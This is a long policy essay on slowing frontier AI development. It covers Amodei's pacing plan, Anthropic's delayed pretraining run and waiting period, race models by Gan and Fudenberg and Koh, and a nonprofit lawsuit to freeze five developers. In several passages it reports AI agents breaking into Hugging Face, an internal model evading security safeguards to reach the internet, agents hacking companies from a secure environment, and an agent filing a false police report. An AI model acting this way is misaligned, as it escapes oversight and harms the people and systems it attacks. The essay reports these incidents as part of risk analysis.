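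On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

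Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm that they have. This doesn't require halting training.

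His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same ongoing access as employees, so that the evaluators can verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

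Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, so subscribers will get less for their money, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

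The plaintiffs still have to show that an essay and some approving replies amount to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wrote that the government should at least issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Antitrust law mainly restricts agreements between competitors, so a company that slows down alone runs much less legal risk. Without a waiver, the law therefore favors slowing down alone, which the companies themselves expect to achieve the least.

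OpenAI did slow down alone that month. It delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) quotes the company as later saying that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to the same standards.

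The same article gives OpenAI's internal scores for how capable its models are, where lower is better. The score fell by less than 0.10 between 2022 and the end of 2025. By late November 2026, it had dropped from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. OpenAI was evidently still advancing very quickly two months after its pause. It might have been further ahead without the pause, but a company that wants binding rules for its rivals also has a reason to emphasize how much acting alone set it back.

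Altman also told OpenAI's employees about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

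Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this period at 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) sees the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

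Other measures could slow Anthropic's research more than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, off the teams that build its models. A six-week delay to a training run can set research back by only six weeks, but the dozens of employees already moved are staying on safety work indefinitely. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

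About five hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety measures improved. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). So OpenAI responded with a proposal for the whole industry rather than a new delay of its own. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest Gemini model's advance.

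Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been public for less than two weeks, and its shares had recently fallen below their initial price of $83. The rise suggests that shareholders didn't expect a six-week delay to make Anthropic lose its position. However, Nolan writes that there were rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them and some experts dismissed them, but investors who believed them would have had a separate reason to buy.

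Some critics doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the delay on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but METR's evaluators could, if they have the access that Amodei promised. Another commenter thought that OpenAI's safety problems in the fall had delayed it by about as long. If so, neither company would have gained much on the other, and Google and the Chinese developers would have gained on both.

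The delay could affect the ranking of the leading models only after rivals release the models they are training now and Anthropic releases the one it postponed. Comparing release dates and test scores from 2027 with those from 2026 would give a first indication, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the delay from the effects of the staff moves, the chip rules and luck.

### How much six weeks slows AI down

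Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are so close together. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks in late 2025.

Anthropic has postponed one training run but has not stopped its research. Its employees can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare a better run for January. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but it still suggests that the postponement has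 a much smaller effect than a six-week halt would.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

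A short wait before using each new model can add up. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. If the developer waits 14 days before using each model, it does those days' research with the older one and loses about 2.3 days of progress in every 60, or 4 percent. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, the same wait would lose seven days in every 60, or 12 percent. The wait slows research more as AI does more of the work, and it recurs with every model, whereas postponing a single run causes only one delay.

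Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short, and disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

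### How long a leader can wait

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates that a leading country can pause for at most about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. That is about twice as long as the follower would need to catch up if it kept its speed, since Gan assumes that it is only six months behind.

The extra time comes from diffusion. In Gan's model the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it learns faster the further behind it is. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. With a gap of *G*, the follower's speed is

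*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the speed of its own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If both stay constant, a follower that starts with a gap of *G*₀ catches a halted leader after

(1/*δ*) · ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

months.

In this example, the gap is measured in months of the leader's progress, and the follower starts six months behind and has been keeping pace. Each month, 0.2 months of its progress come from its own research and 0.8 from the leader, so *a* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.8/6, or 0.133. The formula then gives 12 months for the follower to catch up. It closes more than four of the six months in the first half of that time. The rest takes another six months because the follower has to do most of that work itself.

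However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then calculated that the follower must depend on the leader for 81 percent of its initial progress for both to be true. If the true share were 20 percent, a follower six months behind would catch up in less than seven months. With a share of 80 percent and a lag of three months, which is closer to what recent tests of Chinese models suggest, it would need about six months.

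A high share also means that once the follower in the example has caught up, it moves at only a fifth of the old speed, so progress that used to take a year takes five. The lead would have transferred, but the frontier would advance much more slowly. Z.ai's delayed model suggested a much smaller dependence, though that estimate was rough too. Nobody has measured this share, which largely determines whether a long pause by all the American developers would slow AI for years or for months.

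Gan also models a case closer to the situation of a single American company, in which the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind. The follower catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because, in the model, growing compute and better AI keep speeding up research. Anthropic's closest rivals have similar resources and are usually less than six months behind, so Anthropic could wait only a few months before one of them passed it.

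Gan also considers a leader that slows down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. When the follower depends heavily on copying, the leader can advance very slowly. In Gan's calibration, a leader that normally spends half its compute on making models more capable could cut that share to 0.86 percent and stay ahead. But its lead would shrink, leaving less time for a pause later. The figure also assumes that the follower can't replace what it used to copy, which is a strong assumption for a large country.

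In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do. These figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country builds AI that surpasses top human experts. Without that assumption, the slower country goes on to build the same dangerous systems. If both pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent with the assumption and 79 percent without it.

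Gan finds that a waiting period like Anthropic's can raise the total risk if only the leading country imposes it. The wait makes the leader safer, but it slows the leader most toward the end, when AI is doing much of the research. The follower can then catch up while both have very powerful systems, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast. The result suggests that a waiting period works better as a rule for everyone, which is also what Amodei proposes. It doesn't show that Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mistake, because Gan's scenario has two countries and Anthropic is one of several developers in the same country.

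### When waiting pays

A leader that has time to wait may still prefer to race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and examines when each would slow down without a government forcing it to. Each firm can increase its AI's capability at any speed from 0 to 1. The highest safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time while the more capable firm is above this level, but not while it is at or below it.

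In the simplest case the disaster rate above the safety level is a constant, *λ*. A firm's profits grow at a rate of *α* times its own speed and shrink at a rate of *β* times its rival's speed. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety level and the follower is a little behind and racing. If the leader races too, it adds (1 − *g*)*α* to its growth rate compared with moving only as fast as safety allows, and exposes itself to the disaster rate *λ*. If the follower will keep racing whatever happens, waiting is therefore worthwhile only when

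*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

The leader has more reason to wait if the follower will also slow down once it has caught up. The leader still gives up its advantage, but both firms then earn safe profits.

In this example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the firms care much more about early profits than late ones. The follower starts 0.1 behind. If the leader waits, moving at 0.5 while the follower moves at 1, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the total value of the leader's future profits, relative to its current rate of profit. Fudenberg and Koh report 0.345 and 0.340 for an equivalent level of risk, and the other values follow from their formulas.

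| Disaster rate (*λ*) | Leader races at once | Leader waits, and the follower slows down after catching up | Leader waits, and both race after the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

At a rate of 0.3, the leader should race whatever it expects the follower to do, because the danger is too small to justify losing its advantage. At 1.2, it should wait in either case. At 0.9, it should wait if it trusts the follower to slow down later, and race if it doesn't. In this example, the leader's choice depends on trust when the rate is between about 0.70 and 1.

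Leading AI developers say they are in this middle range, where each would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. In the model, their statements of support in September could help if they changed what each developer expects of the others. But expectations are hard to change when developers can't see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also looked at firms that keep new models secret for a while before deployment. A longer delay lets a firm get further ahead before its rival notices, and for intermediate risks, firms can't slow down together if the delay exceeds a certain length. This supports Amodei's decision to put embedded evaluators first.

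The model leaves out how fast real developers are growing, so it understates the profits they would give up by waiting, which make them less willing to wait. The model also ignores that their managers presumably care whether a disaster kills people as well as whether it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make restraint easier. They also treat the speed at which safety improves, *g*, as fixed, whereas Anthropic moved more than a hundred people to safety work when it slowed down. If that raises *g*, restraint becomes more attractive to every firm, because racing then adds less growth compared with moving at a safe speed.

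### How people behave when they fall behind

Whether a pause makes AI development safer depends partly on how rivals respond and how the company that paused behaves if it loses the lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this kind of behavior by analyzing the choices of 338 participants in an online game, who each played a company racing one other participant to develop a technology.

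In every round, each of the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so neither player knew how long they had to catch up. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, far more than the payments in the individual rounds.

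Unsafe choices put the player's own winnings at risk. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would advance 12 steps, compared with 9 for a player who never chose Unsafe. If that player won, they would have a 40 percent chance of losing everything they had earned in the game.

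The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were not clearly more careful than those facing 60 percent, and people who disliked risk in a separate test were not more careful in the race. The results about rivalry need confirmation because the researchers chose those analyses afterward.

In those analyses, the opponent's last move best predicted a player's next move. When the players were level, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

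The effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being behind was not associated with more Unsafe choices, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Falling behind therefore seems to make careful players more likely to take risks, while players already taking risks tend to continue whether or not they are behind.

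If companies behaved similarly, rivals might follow the example of a careful leader that paused, but the leader might take more risks itself once it had fallen behind. That possible change in its behavior is a reason for a developer to set the conditions for resuming before it pauses, while it still has the lead.

Much of this may not apply to companies. The players were strangers recruited online, with small sums at stake and no colleagues, regulators or reputation to consider. They saw their opponent's choice after every round, whereas AI developers can hide shortcuts in testing for months. A reckless player also risked only their own winnings, while a reckless AI developer endangers everyone and bears only part of the harm, so it has less reason to be careful unless it expects to be sued or lose customers. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's caution or recklessness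 than of how strongly a company would.

### Whether to spend a lead or give it up

Supporters of staying in the race argue that a lead gives a careful developer time to work on safety. In their view, the developer should stay ahead while its systems are still manageable and slow down when they become dangerous, because researchers learn more from a month of safety research on a very powerful model than from a month on a weak one. They argue that a developer that stops too early uses up its lead when the extra time is of little use. Less careful companies then build the dangerous systems, and no one takes notice of the developer's safety practices anymore.

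The biggest problem with this argument is that the leads are short. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but a developer that is three months ahead can provide only three months on its own. Building up a lead also makes rivals hurry, as Amodei concedes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence as well as a race toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, which makes this a bad trade. Amodei also says that a company can influence others' practices without being first, though less strongly, which weakens the case for racing to stay in front.

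The company also decides when to use its lead to slow down, and it will always have commercial reasons to put this off. Anthropic's recent conduct is mixed evidence on whether a company will slow down despite those reasons. It gave up at least six weeks without an incident forcing it to, but the waiting period it chose was less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it recommends for everyone.

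Some critics want a leading developer to shut down and announce that nobody knows how to build the technology safely. They accept that rivals would take its place in the market, but expect the shutdown to change politics. They argue that a company's warnings of extinction would be harder to dismiss if it gave up hundreds of billions of dollars instead of continuing to sell its product. Governments might then take the danger more seriously, and other developers could no longer say that nobody is willing to go first. Some of these critics point out that public attitudes changed quickly after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, began to warn about AI, even though their warnings had little direct effect on the pace of research.

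However, a shutdown can work this way only if people believe the stated reason. Many would suspect that the company was losing money and using a noble reason as cover, although this would be harder to believe of Anthropic after investors bought $81 billion of its shares in November. Governments might also respond by helping the remaining developers, particularly if they feared that China would benefit. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, the Pentagon found other suppliers and did not reconsider its position. A company can also shut down only once, so it couldn't correct the mistake if the shutdown had no effect.

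Whether Anthropic should shut down depends partly on how likely that is to cause a worldwide slowdown. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates Anthropic's reasoning with an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another developer does. If a worldwide slowdown would raise the chance to 95 percent, shutting down would be the better choice only if it had more than a 57 percent chance of causing one. If other developers were nearly as careful as Anthropic, with a 75 percent chance of success, that threshold would fall to 25 percent. A company is therefore harder to persuade to stop if it believes it is much safer than its rivals.

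A company could also stop building stronger models and spend its remaining money on safety research and on campaigning for an international agreement. It would keep some of the influence it would lose by shutting down completely, but it would need investors willing to fund this work. Its researchers would also eventually be studying outdated models unless a rival gave them access to newer ones.

A short pause tests the political argument with less risk. By January, Anthropic will know whether any rival has matched its delay and whether Congress has taken up its proposals. If neither has happened, Anthropic can still resume before most rivals could overtake it.

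## The lawsuit to stop five American developers at once

Anthropic can end its delay once it is satisfied with its own safeguards. The four nonprofits that sued in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 want a judge to take such decisions away from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The five include every developer now at the frontier, so an order against them would remove all the leaders at once.

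### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement of AI systems, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

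The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A typical nuisance is a factory that pollutes a town's river. Here the plaintiffs object to research as well as products, such as letting an AI system design its successor, which happens before the company sells the result.

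Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. This is probably why the plaintiffs claim, as Swenson reported, that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its evidence from the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also quote an investor document, dated two days before the lawsuit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Courts often let a risky activity continue and award damages if it goes wrong, but damages are little use if nobody could pay them, so the warning supports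 the plaintiffs' request for an injunction.

The plaintiffs also allege that AI agents have broken the law without human direction, for instance by gaining unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The plaintiffs want two prohibitions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the five developers from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of the filing. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. On November 13, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

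The plaintiffs may struggle to get this order. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but their case for the injunction much harder to make. Hetzscholdt argues that the plaintiffs treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict with certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, but society permits both because people can assess and manage the risks. The plaintiffs could answer that a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a drug, whereas no American law requires this of AI developers.

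A judge who sided with the plaintiffs would also have to define "more capable". Google might train a model that is better than its predecessor at programming but worse at medicine. Or it might give an existing model ten times as long to think, so that the model solves problems it used to fail. The order would need an agreed set of tests and probably an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models.

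### Who could carry on

The order would leave the defendants in business. They could sell their existing models, make them cheaper and study how to make them safer. They could apparently also release any model finished by November 12. Each developer would be limited to the level of its own best system, so Meta could not even catch up with OpenAI.

Several groups of developers would be free to continue:

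- Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own AI teams and some of the world's largest data centers
- Mistral, the leading European developer
- Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese developers
- start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and any company that someone founds after the order

An injunction generally binds the defendants and anyone who knowingly helps them get around it. Google could not give a half-trained model to a shell company to finish. But Amazon would be free to hire a hundred Google researchers for its own project, because they would be working for Amazon, not Google.

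A win for the plaintiffs could still deter companies they hadn't sued. If a California appeals court upheld the order in a published opinion, trial courts in the state would have to follow its reasoning. The plaintiffs could then sue Amazon as soon as it trained a model as strong as the ones the court had frozen. Amazon might therefore hold back, much as sellers on the surviving darknet markets did after the police closed several others. The threat of a lawsuit would be much weaker for a Chinese developer with no business in California.

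### What would happen to the chips and staff

No defendant would want to leave its chips unused, because they lose value whenever a better generation arrives. A barred developer could use its training chips to serve more customers, which would keep the chips out of frontier work, or it could rent them out.

Some of the chips already belong to likely successors. Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon, and OpenAI has used Microsoft's data centers. If Anthropic stopped training stronger models and gave up part of its capacity, Amazon could train its own models on the same machines. If long contracts required Anthropic to keep paying, it would have a strong reason to rent the capacity to someone else. Chinese developers would have trouble renting it because of the rule that took effect in November.

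How the staff would respond is harder to predict. A company that expects to win on appeal would try to keep its research teams together, and the defendants would still have plenty of revenue to pay them. Some researchers would move to safety work. Others would want to keep building stronger models and would have to leave to do so. California law would let them join a competitor the next day. Many would probably wait to see how the appeal went, so most departures might come months after the order.

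Hiring researchers would probably help Amazon more than getting more chips, since its best model trails even though it has easy access to chips. Hiring might not be enough, because Meta recruited researchers in 2025 and still had not closed the gap a year later. But Meta was chasing companies that kept improving, while researchers who moved to Amazon after an injunction would only have to rebuild what they had already built.

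Microsoft might reach the frontier even sooner by using its license to OpenAI's technology. If the license allowed it to train OpenAI's existing models further, and the court didn't consider this a way around the order, Microsoft would start at or near the frontier. The order might then delay progress by only the month or two Microsoft needed to assemble a team.

### How long the frontier would stand still

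The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of the delay. In Raschka's comparison on December 3, Moonshot's best model was 93 days (3.1 months) behind the leaders' public models, and Amazon's was 177 days (5.8 months) behind.

This analysis first assumes that none of the defendants' chips or researchers contribute to frontier work elsewhere. Moonshot would lack both American chips and leaders to learn from, so its relative speed might be about 0.4, the earlier estimate for a Chinese developer in that position. Amazon would keep its chips but have no leaders to learn from. Z.ai's delay suggested a speed of 0.75 to 0.86 for a follower that loses such help, so 0.8 is a reasonable guess for Amazon. Both figures also assume that the companies had been keeping pace with the leaders.

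If Amazon instead hired many of the researchers and rented the data centers, it might match the leaders' old speed, or even reach 1.2 times that speed by combining people and machines that five companies had used separately. No study has measured this, so 1.2 is only an illustration.

| New leader | Defendants' chips and staff | Speed | Months to reach the old frontier | Distance from the old path after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
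|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Stay out of frontier work | 0.4 | 7.6 | 10.3 behind | 17.5 behind | 24.7 behind |
| Amazon | Stay out of frontier work | 0.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 behind | 10.6 behind | 13.0 behind |
| Amazon | Some move to Amazon | 1.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 behind | 5.8 behind | 5.8 behind |
| Amazon | Most move to Amazon | 1.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 behind | 1.0 behind | 1.4 ahead |

If the resources stay out of frontier work, Moonshot initially leads the remaining developers. Amazon overtakes it after about seven months and passes the old frontier soon afterward. Moonshot would set the frontier only if Amazon, Microsoft and the other American developers also stopped or barely tried.

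The frontier stands still for about five to seven months in all three Amazon cases, so the plaintiffs would get their pause whatever happened to the chips and staff. After two years, though, the delay ranges from one month to almost eleven. The order could easily seem a success after six months, but after three years it might turn out to have made AI progress slightly faster.

The result depends more on how many chips and staff move than on the exact lag. If Amazon's speed rises in a straight line from 0.8 when nothing moves to 1.2 when nearly everything does, each tenth of the resources that moves adds 0.04 to its speed and shortens the two-year delay by about a month. A one-month error in the measured lag also changes the result by one month. But the lag is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few months, whereas nobody knows whether a tenth of the resources would move or nine tenths.

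The defendants' models would remain on sale, so followers could keep learning from them until they reached the same level. The standstill without any transfer might then be closer to six months than seven. But the defendants' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones, and Amazon would have to match those too before the true frontier moved. If the unreleased models are three months ahead, the two-year delay is three months longer in all three Amazon cases.

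If an appeals court lifted the order after four months, before any follower in the table had passed the leaders, the frontier would be at most four months behind where it would have been without the order. The delay would be shorter if the defendants had spent that time preparing experiments and data for their next models.

### Would the successors be less careful?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition (summer 2026), seven independent experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities, protecting whistleblowers and planning for extreme risks. The scores follow the American school scale, on which an A is 4.0.

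| Developer | Grade | Score | Defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The defendants average 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the four developers outside the lawsuit. All five defendants have published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The other four have not, according to the Future of Life Institute.

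The experts still gave no developer more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. The leaders' remaining advantage is mostly in testing and openness, and less in readiness to stop.

The Index probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Companies earn credit for publishing information, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, so a company that tests its models carefully but tells outsiders little will get a poor grade. This could affect Chinese developers in particular, since they leave much of the subject to government regulation. The experts don't accept that as an excuse and describe it as "complete passivity" toward the most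 extreme risks.

The Index also doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft or Moonshot, the developers most likely to take the lead. It is therefore good evidence that the other developers outside the lawsuit are less careful than the leaders, but it provides no evidence about these three.

Moonshot's record is better than some American critics might expect of a Chinese company. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its latest Kimi model, giving up some of the model's hacking ability to limit misuse. This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can strip out the safeguards that make it refuse, but would have to train it on the missing material to add the knowledge back.

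Amazon's best model is also open-weight, and open-weight developers can't correct a mistake after release. When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off within hours. Moonshot and Amazon could not do that once thousands of people had copied a model. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. However, a company that took the lead might stop publishing its weights because it could earn more by selling access to the best model in the world.

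The defendants also differ in how well their models resist misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave that help for under $300. An order against all five developers would therefore stop some careless work too, which an order against Anthropic alone would not.

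The most careful leading developers have also failed badly. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment.

The successor's level of caution also depends on where the staff go. If Amazon hired whole teams from Anthropic and OpenAI, it would probably gain some of their safety methods along with their skill at training models. If those teams stayed where they are, Amazon or Moonshot would move more slowly but would have to rely on its own safety methods. The outcome with the longest delay could therefore also have the least careful leader, although the barred companies could publish safety research for it to use.

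### Stopping everyone

Some critics of the industry want all frontier work to stop everywhere. That would leave no other developer to take the lead, but it requires governments to detect and stop every serious attempt to build a stronger model. This is easier while such attempts need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, and becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Above all, China has to take part, and a California court can't compel it to.

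Grace argues that people overestimate how hard it is to hold back a valuable technology. Her examples include cloning and genetically modifying humans, which hardly anyone pursues, even though no explicit international agreement prevents it and it might make a country more competitive. The American government also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

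These examples show that economic value doesn't make a technology inevitable. But hardly any company was earning billions from human cloning when countries turned against it, and its researchers faced widespread moral disapproval. AI developers have paying customers, rich investors and a government that mostly wants them to succeed. Grace's more useful point is that people tend to treat any obstacle that isn't permanent or complete as worthless. A six-month delay at the frontier is still a gain, though a limited one.

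### Whether China would gain

Opponents of a halt fear that it would hand the lead to China. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason for rapid development, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. These opponents assume that Chinese developers want to take the lead and can get enough chips to do so, and that an American order would hold back only Americans.

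The San Francisco lawsuit supports this argument less than a national ban would. As long as Amazon and Microsoft can continue, Chinese developers have to overtake them as well as catch up with the frozen models. If all American developers stopped, the table's figures for Moonshot would apply, and a Chinese company would take the lead after seven or eight months. Progress would then be very slow unless China obtained more chips. Someone who worries mainly about AI itself might welcome this outcome, but someone more worried about Chinese power would not.

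Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that trying to beat China to superintelligence is dangerous for three reasons. The United States could lose. The race could lead to war, because each side would fear a sudden shift in power and neither could count the other's AI systems as easily as its missiles. And both countries could cut corners on safety and lose control of superhuman AI, in which case it wouldn't matter who had built it. They conclude that the United States should work on safety both alone and with China, and note that China doesn't yet appear determined to race.

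That observation describes China while the United States is ahead. An American halt might change China's plans by putting the lead within reach. It might also make Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate, because they could see that the Americans had stopped. Rendall and colleagues make the stronger argument about the dangers of a race, but they can't show how China would respond to a court order that none of its officials had negotiated.

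### Limits on computing power

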